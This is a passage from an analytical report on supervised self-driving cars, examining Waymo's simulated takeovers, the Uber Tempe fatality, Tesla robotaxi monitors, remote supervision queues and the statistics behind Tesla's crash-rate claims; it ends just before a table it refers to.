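Uber's self-driving division screened and trained its safety drivers in 2018, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Applicants could have no more than three minor traffic violations in the previous three years and no serious ones in the previous seven. Training lasted at least three weeks. It included a closed course where motorised dummies represented pedestrians, some of them jaywalking, and ended with supervised drives alongside a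 mentor.

Uber's safety drivers had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They could drive at most ten hours a day, with a break of 20 to 40 minutes after no more than four and a half hours. Uber banned phones and pointed a camera at the driver. One of these drivers was nevertheless watching television on her phone when her car killed a pedestrian.

### Waymo's simulated collisions

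*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) estimates what Waymo's cars in the suburbs of Phoenix would have done if their safety drivers had not intervened. The cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 with a trained driver at the wheel, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. The paper also includes 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.

Whenever a driver took over, Waymo reconstructed the next few seconds as if the software had stayed in control:

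1. Engineers gave the software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from the moment of the takeover, and simulated where it would have driven. They used the version that had been running in the car, since later versions had benefited from the same incidents.
2. They checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road.
3. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. A driver behind the Waymo car, for instance, would have slowed down if it had.
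4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact and from what the car had hit.

The paper counts every contact, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag deployed or expected to deploy | 3 | 5 |
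| Total | 18 | 29 |

In two of the 29 simulated cases, the driver's intervention made the collision milder but did not prevent it, so drivers prevented 27 contacts. Waymo classified those two cases by their worse, simulated outcomes. Of the 18 actual contacts, 17 happened with a driver present and one with nobody at the wheel. Including the two milder collisions, 19 contacts happened with a driver present.

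The drivers prevented 27 of the 46 contacts, a catch rate of 59 per cent, but this figure is unfair to them. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, usually at low speed while the Waymo car was waiting or slowing down. In the other four, someone touched a stationary car, reversed into the Waymo car, changed lanes into it or ran a red light. A supervisor could have done little about most of these. If the drivers could have done nothing about any of the 17, they missed only two contacts out of 29, or 7 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with a miss rate of 7 to 41 per cent, probably towards the lower end.

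Even the lower figure is an imperfect miss rate, because the simulations started only from takeovers and so left out errors that the driver overlooked but that ended harmlessly. The models of other road users also gave a single response to each situation, whereas a real driver might have been distracted or unusually quick. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some takeovers they judged harmless might have prevented a real one.

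Many of the simulated contacts were also not software errors in the usual sense. In one, a car came towards the Waymo car in the wrong lane at night. The simulated software braked to a complete stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The human driver did better, although the software had done nothing wrong. The contacts closest to ordinary software errors were four in which another car tried to pass on the right as the Waymo car slowed for a right turn, and the simulated software turned across the other car's path.

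The drivers prevented one contact every 226,000 miles. At an assumed average of 25 mph, that is about 9,000 hours, so a full-time safety driver would prevent one every four or five years. Koopman and Osyk would expect attention to suffer when failures are that rare. However, the drivers took over much more often. Over 99.9 per cent of takeovers prevented no contact, which implies more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Most had nothing to do with safety, but they may have helped keep drivers involved.

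Schwall and colleagues expect Waymo's safety drivers to avoid collisions better than ordinary motorists do. Waymo selects people with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving, restricts their phone use and continually checks them for drowsiness. The researchers also argue that these drivers can give the road their full attention because they don't have to steer or navigate. They don't test this argument, and research on vigilance gives reason to doubt it, since people with less to do often pay less attention.

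The results are still good evidence that well-managed safety drivers prevent collisions, including some that would have set off airbags. They do not show how these drivers cope with the most dangerous errors, because 6.1 million miles is too short a distance to measure severe crashes. Waymo's later crash statistics mostly cover cars with nobody at the wheel, so they cannot be used to update this measurement of safety drivers.

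### The crash in Tempe, Arizona

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 45 mph on a route its 44-year-old safety driver had completed 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

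| Time before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | Classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2–2.7 s | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classes her as a bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
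| 1.5 s | Classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Braking still suppressed | Looks at the road |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | | Starts steering left |
| 0 s | Hits the woman at 39 mph | |
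| 0.7 s after | | Brakes |

The software never classed her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking across the road. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, so Uber was relying on them to handle a common situation.

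#### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The woman was in plain view for at least 5.6 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s² from about 1.3 seconds before impact could have stopped the car, so a driver who reacted to the sight of someone walking into the road had about 4.3 seconds to start braking.

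A driver who waited for the car to slow down would have had much less time. If the software normally braked at 3.5 m/s², it would have had to start about 2.9 seconds before impact. A driver who noticed only then that it was not braking would have had about 1.6 seconds to respond, slightly less than the 1.8-second average used earlier for an attentive supervisor. Uber's drivers therefore had to watch for hazards as well as for mistakes by the car.

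The safety driver spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the stretch of road where it later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction near the time of the crash, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

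Limits on shifts could not have helped, because the safety driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes. A gaze monitor might have helped. Under the UN rules described in the previous section, a car would have warned her five seconds into her 26.5-second look down and begun to stop 18 seconds into it. During her last look down, however, the first warning might not have come until she looked up on her own.

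#### Suppressed braking

Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so it had programmed the car to wait one second after recognising an emergency. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, or the driver took over. If the car could still avoid the collision after the pause by braking within its limits, it braked. Otherwise, it only sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

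A pause is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms if the driver is watching. But the car gave no alert when the pause began, so a driver who had looked away learned of the emergency only when the pause ended. The design therefore depended most on the driver's attention when the software had recognised a hazard too late.

Uber's software also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Even so, it suggests that Uber disabled a backup that could have saved her and relied on the driver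 instead.

#### The second crew member and Uber's oversight

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car had a second employee in the front passenger seat, who watched the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. After installing a tablet that simplified the note-taking, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, kept two people in its cars.

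Two people in the car miss more than two independent observers would, since both may trust the software and one may be busy taking notes. But a driver is unlikely to stream television for 39 minutes beside a colleague. The NTSB found that removing the second person had increased the driver's workload and taken away a safeguard.

Uber seldom checked on its drivers by reviewing recordings from the camera it had installed, and usually did so after someone had reported an infraction. These reviews caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Since it found that many with so few checks, there may well have been others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. Her employer had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter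 of 2017.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the driver was distracted by her phone and failed to monitor the road and the system. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

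When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and monitored their attention in real time. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped suppressing braking by its own software and limited the cars to 25 mph. It reported no increase in false alarms at that speed.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. They later charged the driver with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

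Supervision also failed in other ways in some of Uber's earlier, minor crashes. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. In one of the other four, the driver did not steer away from a bent bollard and the car hit it. In another, the driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

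### Tesla's robotaxi monitors

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car's front passenger seat, which has no steering wheel or pedals. In videos of early rides, monitors kept a hand near the door-release button, which observers took to be an emergency stop, and the screen showed commands to pull over or stop in the lane.

A monitor with these controls could correct some failures to brake if the command took effect quickly enough. The monitor could not steer the car back from a swerve, however, and stopping in the middle of a junction might create a new danger. Even a monitor as attentive as Waymo's drivers would therefore lack part of what makes a safety driver useful.

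In January 2026, Tesla began giving some robotaxi rides without a monitor in the car, reportedly with employees following in another car. The employees could see the robotaxi from behind, but they would have been even less able than a monitor inside it to correct a sudden error.

Tesla reported nine crashes to NHTSA between July and November 2025. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, divides roughly 500,000 miles by these crashes to get one every 55,000 miles. The mileage is a rounded figure from Electrek. If it is wrong by a quarter in either direction, the average distance between crashes is about 42,000 to 69,000 miles. Chance adds more uncertainty than the mileage does, because there were so few crashes. Even if the mileage is exact, nine crashes are compatible with an underlying rate of one every 29,000 to 122,000 miles.

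Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one crash every 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported crashes. Neither figure is a close match, because companies must report incidents to NHTSA that a motorist might never mention to the police. One of the nine was a collision with an animal. In a later case, described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at 29 mph, and a passenger later reported seeking medical care.

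Waymo's 2019 fleet is a better comparison because it also had a trained employee in each car, and Waymo counted even the slightest contact. The fleet had 19 actual contacts in 6.1 million miles with a driver present, or one every 321,000 miles. Tesla's robotaxis crashed nearly six times as often per mile, even though Waymo used a broader definition. Austin's streets may be harder to drive than suburban Phoenix's, and the software was different, so the gap does not measure the effect of moving the supervisor to the passenger seat. It does show that a paid monitor aboard does not guarantee a low crash rate.

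By February 2026, the total for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had risen to 14 crashes, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla had redacted its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders could not tell whether a monitor had tried to intervene.

Tesla later released fuller descriptions of the crashes, which showed that two involved remote operators. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in July 2025 a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator who took over sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers. Engadget places the monitors behind the wheel, which conflicts with the usual account of where they sat. Either way, these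 crashes belong in the second term of the extended formula, the harm caused by human interventions.

The service has since spread beyond Austin and begun using the Cybercab, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an investigation soon after Cybercab rides began in Austin, according to Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA)’s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe*. Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by 19 November 2026, two months into the service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). That number does not give a meaningful crash rate without the distance driven or an account of who was at fault.

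In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) calculates that crashes across the robotaxi fleet have been rising faster than mileage, and counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest reports to NHTSA. If the trend is real, possible causes include the removal of monitors, new cities and busier roads. To separate them, Tesla would have to publish its mileage with and without a monitor in each city.

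### One remote supervisor for several cars

A safety driver in every car is expensive, so developers would like one person to supervise several cars remotely. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) works out what this would require for automated cars merging onto a highway. In its model, a car calls for a supervisor only when it and another vehicle could both physically reach the merge point within a few seconds. The supervisor then drives the car until the merge is complete.

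This adds a new way to miss an error, because every supervisor may be busy. If k supervisors share the work and a is the average number of requests that would be in progress at once if all were answered, then:

**share of requests unanswered = (aᵏ ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᵏ ÷ k!)**

If a fleet makes 600 requests an hour and each takes a supervisor 30 seconds, the requests add up to five hours of work every hour. Five supervisors would leave 28 per cent of requests unanswered, and ten would leave 1.8 per cent. At least 14 would be needed to leave fewer than one in 1,000 unanswered. An unanswered request would not necessarily lead to a crash, because the trigger is set cautiously and most merges would go well without help.

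The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. A storm or a power cut could trigger requests from many cars at once, and a team large enough for an ordinary evening would then be too small.

Hickert and colleagues found that reducing how often cars need a supervisor helps more than adding supervisors. If automated cars on the highway transmit their planned movements to merging cars and make room for them, far fewer merges require a human. In one calculated case, with 30 per cent of vehicles automated, the supervisors could answer 99.9999 per cent of requests. The number of supervisors needed per car also falls as more cars join the system. These are calculations for one manoeuvre on an idealised road, and no human supervisors took part.

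The model allows 5 to 8 seconds for a person to take control safely, a range drawn from earlier research. That delay is workable for a merge, which a car can anticipate, but far too long for a swerve towards an oncoming car, where even someone already watching had about a second to react. A car that relies on a remote supervisor must therefore handle sudden dangers by itself. It must also recognise when to ask for help, which it cannot do if it has failed to detect the other vehicle. A safety driver in the car can correct such a failure, but a remote supervisor waiting for a request would not be alerted to it.

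## What crash and mileage records show about supervised cars

If supervision works as its defenders claim, cars using a supervised driving system should crash less often than the same cars driven by hand. Owners have driven much farther than any test fleet, so their records should be the best evidence, but most of the figures come from Tesla, which also decides what to count.

### Tesla's published crash rates

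Tesla compares its supervised cars in North America with Teslas that people drive by hand and with the average American vehicle. A major collision, in its statistics, is roughly one that sets off an airbag. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* gives these averages:

| | Distance per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 5.1 million miles |
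| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking | 2.3 million miles |
| Average American vehicle, as estimated by Tesla | 699,000 miles |

Tesla later reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

The sevenfold advantage that Tesla cited to the Senate comes from comparing the first row with the last. But Teslas driven by hand already go 3.3 times as far between crashes as the average, which leaves a factor of about 2.2 that could be due to the supervised system.

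Much of the advantage over the average vehicle comes from which crashes Tesla counts. Reuters' May 2026 investigation, *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, found that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Reuters calculated that this mismatch inflated Tesla's claimed safety by a factor of three, nearly the whole gap between hand-driven Teslas and the average vehicle.

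Tesla defends its use of federal data on tow-away crashes by saying that no other federal database comes closer to its own definition of a crash. A broader database of police-reported crashes would be a worse match, since 71.7 per cent of those crashes in 2023 only damaged property. However, Reuters points out that the tow-away data also record whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have made a closer comparison.

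Car age also skews the comparison in Tesla's favor. The average Tesla on the road is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to Head Topics' *Tesla's FSD Safety Claims Under Fire*, a summary of the Reuters investigation. Newer cars of every make have safety features that older ones lack. However, the federal data omit crashes that nobody reported to the police, which biases the comparison against Tesla by making average drivers look safer than they are.

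Tesla also publishes separate American averages for highways, other roads and minor collisions. It estimated these by applying the proportions found in its own hand-driven fleet to the national figure, so the averages provide no independent check on its claims.

Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten called the result misleading marketing. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, likewise concludes that the fine print undermines all of the headline claims. These criticisms apply mainly to the comparison with the average vehicle. The comparison with hand-driven Teslas uses the same cars, sensors and definition of a crash, so it needs separate treatment.

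### Road mix

Highways have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets, and people use the software more on highways. According to Tesla's European evidence, 63 per cent of supervised driving in North America in 2025 was on highways, compared with 46 per cent of manual driving in Teslas with active safety features.

Tesla's older Autopilot statistics did not adjust for road type. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025 and one per 993,000 miles without it. Since Autopilot is mainly a highway system, this comparison partly measures how much safer highways are than other roads.

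*Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) summarises Tesla's European customer data, which separate the two kinds of road. The data cover about 70,000 users in five countries from 10 April to 24 August 2026.

| | Collisions, supervised | Million km, supervised | Collisions, by hand | Million km, by hand | Rate by hand ÷ rate supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 | 65.5 | 137 | 578.1 | 5.2 |
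| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 | 490 | 717.6 | 2.8 |
| All roads | 12 | 102.1 | 627 | 1,295.7 | 4.1 |

Tesla's headline figure is the 4.1 in the bottom row, which does not adjust for road mix. If people had driven the same 65.5 million km of highway and 36.6 million km of other roads by hand, they would have had about 40.5 collisions at the manual crash rate for each road type. That is 3.4 times the 12 that occurred under supervision.

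With only 12 collisions, the true ratio after this adjustment could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.5. Alvarez notes that Tesla's July figure, based on 65 million km, was 5.2 and fell to 4.1 as more driving was recorded.

A benefit of this size would still be large, and road mix cannot explain it. The benefit is smaller in other regions. In North America, where Tesla also separates the types of road, it is the 40 to 69 per cent mentioned earlier. 24tv.ua's *Tesla випустила звіт про повністю автономне керування і вразила всіх результатами* reports a benefit of 40 per cent over 160 million km in Australia and New Zealand, though that comparison may not allow for road mix.

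### Drivers choose the easy kilometres

Danger can vary greatly along the same highway. When a driver switches the system off for roadworks, heavy rain or a confusing junction, the riskiest kilometres count as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet statistics do not control for this.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Owners drive 100 million km, of which 90 million are easy, with one collision every 10 million km, and 10 million are hard, with one collision every million km. The software has no effect on safety in either case. If owners use it for half of the easy driving and none of the hard driving, the records look like this:

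| | Million km | Collisions | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 45 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| By hand | 55 | 14.5 | 0.26 |

The supervised cars in this example appear 2.6 times as safe, even though the software prevented no crashes. Selective use alone could therefore produce an advantage about as large as the one Tesla reports in North America. The example doesn't show that Tesla's advantage is an illusion, because nobody knows how selectively real drivers use the software.

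Tesla could largely solve this problem by offering a free trial to randomly chosen owners and comparing all crashes of their cars with all crashes of other owners' cars, whether the driver or the software was steering. Tesla says its American fleet has more than three million vehicles and covers over 30 billion miles a year. A million cars without the trial would have about 720 major collisions in two months. If a million cars with the trial used the system for 30 per cent of their driving, and it halved collisions during that driving, they would have about 110 fewer. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

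### Takeovers just before a crash

Drivers often grab the wheel or brake just before impact, so counting only crashes with the system still on would miss many of the software's errors. Tesla counts a crash as supervised if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* shows that Tesla already used this rule for Autopilot in 2021.

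Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected to the rule in a letter to NHTSA, arguing that dangerous software can force a driver to take over moments before a collision (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Federal reporting requirements use a 30-second window.

The difference between Tesla's five-second rule and a 30-second rule probably matters little for most urgent takeovers. When a driver takes over after a swerve or a missed obstacle and still crashes, the crash usually comes less than five seconds later, so Tesla's rule counts it. The rule leaves out slower sequences, such as when the software enters the wrong side of a divided road and the driver spends ten seconds trying to get out before crashing. A 30-second rule would count that crash, but it would also count crashes in which the driver took over safely and then made a mistake of their own. Tesla could publish both counts.

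The senators also point out that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Tesla concedes in its safety report that lost connections and damage may keep it from recording some events. The missing crashes would tend to be severe. The figures for manual driving would also omit some crashes for this reason, so the comparison is biased only if such losses are more common in one group.

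Tesla also cites near-crash measures as evidence. In North America, automatic emergency braking intervened 74 to 84 per cent less often with the supervised system on than in manual driving. This may reflect fewer close calls. But if emergency braking relies on the same cameras and similar software, it may miss the same obstacles as the driving software, and a dangerous error would then trigger no intervention.

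### Insurance data

Independent researchers cannot see Tesla's logs, so they have used insurance claims and police reports. In July 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), published studies of Nissan's and BMW's partial automation systems. They compared cars with these systems to similar cars without them, and found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, described partial automation as a convenience, like power windows and heated seats.

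Some Nissans with partial automation crashed less. But the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers were less likely to be using the automation, so it may have come from something else about those cars, such as better headlights.

The same kind of research easily detects the benefit of automatic emergency braking, which cuts front-to-rear crashes by about half without requiring drivers to supervise any software.

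A serious limitation of these studies is that researchers knew which cars had partial automation but not whether it was on when they crashed. If owners use a system for 10 per cent of their driving and it halves crashes during that driving, their total crashes fall by only 5 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from chance. "Little evidence of benefit" is therefore compatible with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm during use. The systems studied were also much simpler than Tesla's current software. No independent study since then seems to have compared Full Self-Driving with manual driving in the same cars without relying on Tesla's data.

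### What 24 million kilometres without "relevant incidents" can show

In June 2026, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". RDW did not define a relevant incident.

A record of zero events still sets an upper limit on how common the events can be. If they happen at random at an average rate r per kilometre, then:

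**chance of no events in 24 million km = e^(−24,000,000 × r)**

If relevant incidents happened once every 8 million km, that chance would be 5 per cent. The Dutch record therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that they happen no more than once every 8 million km. How reassuring this is depends on which events RDW counted as relevant.

Statistics Netherlands counted 675 road deaths in 2024, and Dutch motor vehicles cover very roughly 140 billion km a year, or about one death every 200 million km. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV estimates about 8,000 serious injuries a year, or one every 17.5 million km. The table uses these round figures and the Tesla collision rates given earlier.

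| Event | Average distance between events | Expected in 24 million km | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road death, all Dutch traffic | 200 million km | 0.12 | 89% |
| Serious injury, all Dutch traffic | 17.5 million km | 1.4 | 25% |
| Collision, European Teslas driven by hand | 2.1 million km | 11.6 | About 1 in 100,000 |

Cars with the average Dutch death rate would have had an 89 per cent chance of covering this distance without a death. The record is compatible even with a death rate 25 times the average. It is also weak evidence about serious injuries, and weaker than the table suggests, because many of the 8,000 are cyclists hurt in falls or collisions that involved no motor vehicle.

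But if RDW counted all collisions as Tesla defines them, zero would be impressive, because hand-driven Teslas would have had 11 or 12 over the same distance. Tesla's later figures make it doubtful that RDW counted this way. Tesla reported 12 collisions in 102.1 million km, which should include the 24 million km driven in the Netherlands. If the collision rate was constant, the chance that all 12 happened outside those 24 million km is about 4 per cent. RDW may have used a narrower definition, perhaps leaving out crashes that other drivers caused.

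Supervised cars would need to cover about 600 million km without a death before we could be 95 per cent confident that their death rate is lower than that of average Dutch traffic. Alvarez reports that European owners were driving about a million km a day by September. At that rate, it would take around 20 months. A fair comparison with other new cars would take longer, because their death rate is lower than average.

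The Dutch cars had also driven only about 600 km each with the system. In the field trials described earlier, drivers became less attentive over their first month. New users' records may therefore be better in their first weeks than a year later. RDW has required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually for the time being, which should make such a change easier to detect.

Tesla's test drives in Europe provide even less information about rare events. The test drivers covered 793,000 miles (1.28 million km) without a collision that Tesla attributes to the software. That record shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate of such collisions is at most one every 426,000 km, which is about twice the rate of police-reported crashes in the United States.

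### Whether drivers had time to respond

NHTSA's closing report on its Autopilot investigation, EA22-002, published in April 2024, gives more detail than crash rates, which do not show why supervisors failed. The agency reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another driver being at fault or Autopilot not being in use, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

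| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver would have had adequate time to respond | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. Most of the drivers it examined braked and steered late or not at all.

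A driver at 120 km/h who sees a stationary vehicle five seconds ahead has about 2.9 seconds to start braking hard. Most attentive drivers would brake in time, but by the earlier estimate about 8 per cent would not. Slow reactions by attentive drivers could therefore explain some of the 59 crashes, but hardly those in which the hazard was in view for ten seconds.

The report is good evidence that drivers crash because they are not watching or do not act, which are A and W in the miss-rate formula. It is much weaker evidence about T, the share of errors that leave too little time, because NHTSA included crashes in the group of 211 only if the driver had adequate time. Some of the crashes without adequate time may be among those in which cars slid off wet roads, and others among the 489 that the agency set aside. The 211 crashes therefore do not show that nearly all of Autopilot's errors were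 slow enough to correct.

The 111 crashes after an inadvertent disengagement may be cases of the confusion described earlier, in which drivers do not notice that they have switched the software off.

### Red lights and oncoming lanes

A newer NHTSA inquiry, PE25012, concerns errors that may leave less time for the driver to react. The agency opened it in October 2025. Collision Repair Mag reports that it covers about 2.9 million Teslas that may fail to obey traffic signals and stop signs. Reuters describes cars that ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic.

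NHTSA began its inquiry with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December 2025, the agency had identified at least 80 violations. The inquiry was still open in May 2026, when Reuters counted it among four active investigations of Tesla's driving software.

Several owners complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do as it approached a red light, and NHTSA said it would examine whether drivers had enough time to intervene. The time available probably varies from case to case. A driver approaching a red light can notice from some distance that the car is not slowing down, but if the car stops at the light and then sets off, the driver has perhaps two seconds before it is in the junction.

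Most of the first 58 reports did not involve a crash, so crash statistics would have missed those violations. But complaints cannot give an error rate either, because few owners write to a regulator after running a red light on an empty street, and NHTSA does not know how many lights the same cars handled correctly.

### Fatal crashes that came to light in autumn 2026

Starting in September 2026, journalists matched police accounts of fatal crashes with reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In each case, Tesla had recorded that its driver assistance was engaged.

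| Place and date | What is known |
|---|---|
| Interstate 4, Florida, 6 October 2025 | A Model 3 stopped in a motorway lane. A truck hit it from behind, and its driver died. |
| Mesa, Arizona, 31 October 2025 | A Model 3 stopped on a motorway. A pickup hit it, and its driver died. |
| Clute, Texas, May 2026 | A Model 3 left the road and hit a disused swimming-pool building. Tesla recorded 104 mph before the crash. The driver died. |
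| Buena Vista, New Jersey, reported September 2026 | A Model 3 ran a stop sign. An 82-year-old man died. |
| Vineland, New Jersey, 22 August 2026 | A Model Y crossed the central reservation and hit an oncoming car, whose driver died. |
| Naples, Florida, 30 September 2026 | A Model X left the road, hit a traffic-light pole and rolled over. A passenger died. |

The first three entries come from OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026), and the Buena Vista crash comes from Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026). UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* covers Vineland, and its *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* covers Naples. The three crashes reported in November in Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal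 crashes* (2026) may overlap with the last entries in the table.

Tesla marks these reports "Verified Engaged", which means its data confirm that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. It withholds as confidential business information the description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. People outside Tesla and NHTSA cannot tell whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving without the version, and often cannot tell who was steering without the description. At Vineland, for instance, the driver may have taken over before the car crossed the grass.

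Missing details make it hard to interpret the two fatal crashes in which cars stopped on motorways. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* notes that the public link to driver assistance rests on matching crashes with redacted reports. The software may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, which would be a dangerous error that the supervisor failed to correct. Or the driver may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the monitoring system may have stopped the car because the driver no longer responded. In that case, the system would have worked as its makers intended, but the result was fatal because the car stopped in a live lane.

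Police initially suspected a medical emergency in the Clute crash. The driver may also have been pressing the accelerator, as prosecutors allege the driver in the Katy case was. The public record does not show that driver assistance caused the Clute crash.

The number of these crashes also does not show that supervised Teslas are unusually deadly. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the nearly 2 billion miles that owners drove with the current version of Full Self-Driving hardware in 2025 would have resulted in about 23 deaths. The journalists' list is incomplete, and some of the cars on it may have been using Autopilot, so it cannot be used to calculate a comparable death rate.

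NHTSA's full database does not have enough information to calculate a crash rate either. The senators complain in their letter that manufacturers do not have to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive. They also say that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of such crashes.

Motorhead has tried to combine the database with Tesla's own mileage. He counts 950 crashes with airbag deployment involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, 414 of them off the highway. Highway crashes rose by 160 per cent on the year before and crashes elsewhere by 186 per cent. He considers both increases faster than the growth in mileage. Over a similar period, the share of supervised driving off the highway rose from 36 to 42 per cent. At the European crash rates above, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by only 7 to 10 per cent,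 so it cannot explain a large deterioration. However, the database also includes Autopilot crashes and crashes that other drivers caused.

### Why corrected errors leave no trace

When a supervisor brakes in time for a pedestrian the software has missed, the crash statistics look the same as if the software had made no mistake. Former Tesla employees who labelled video for training told Reuters they had seen videos of drivers taking over at the last second because the software had failed to recognise people in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the videos.

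A crash rate is the error rate multiplied by the miss rate, so different combinations of the two can give the same crash rate. European Teslas under supervision had one collision every 8.5 million km. If we assume for simplicity that each collision resulted from a software error that the driver missed, any row of this table would produce that rate.

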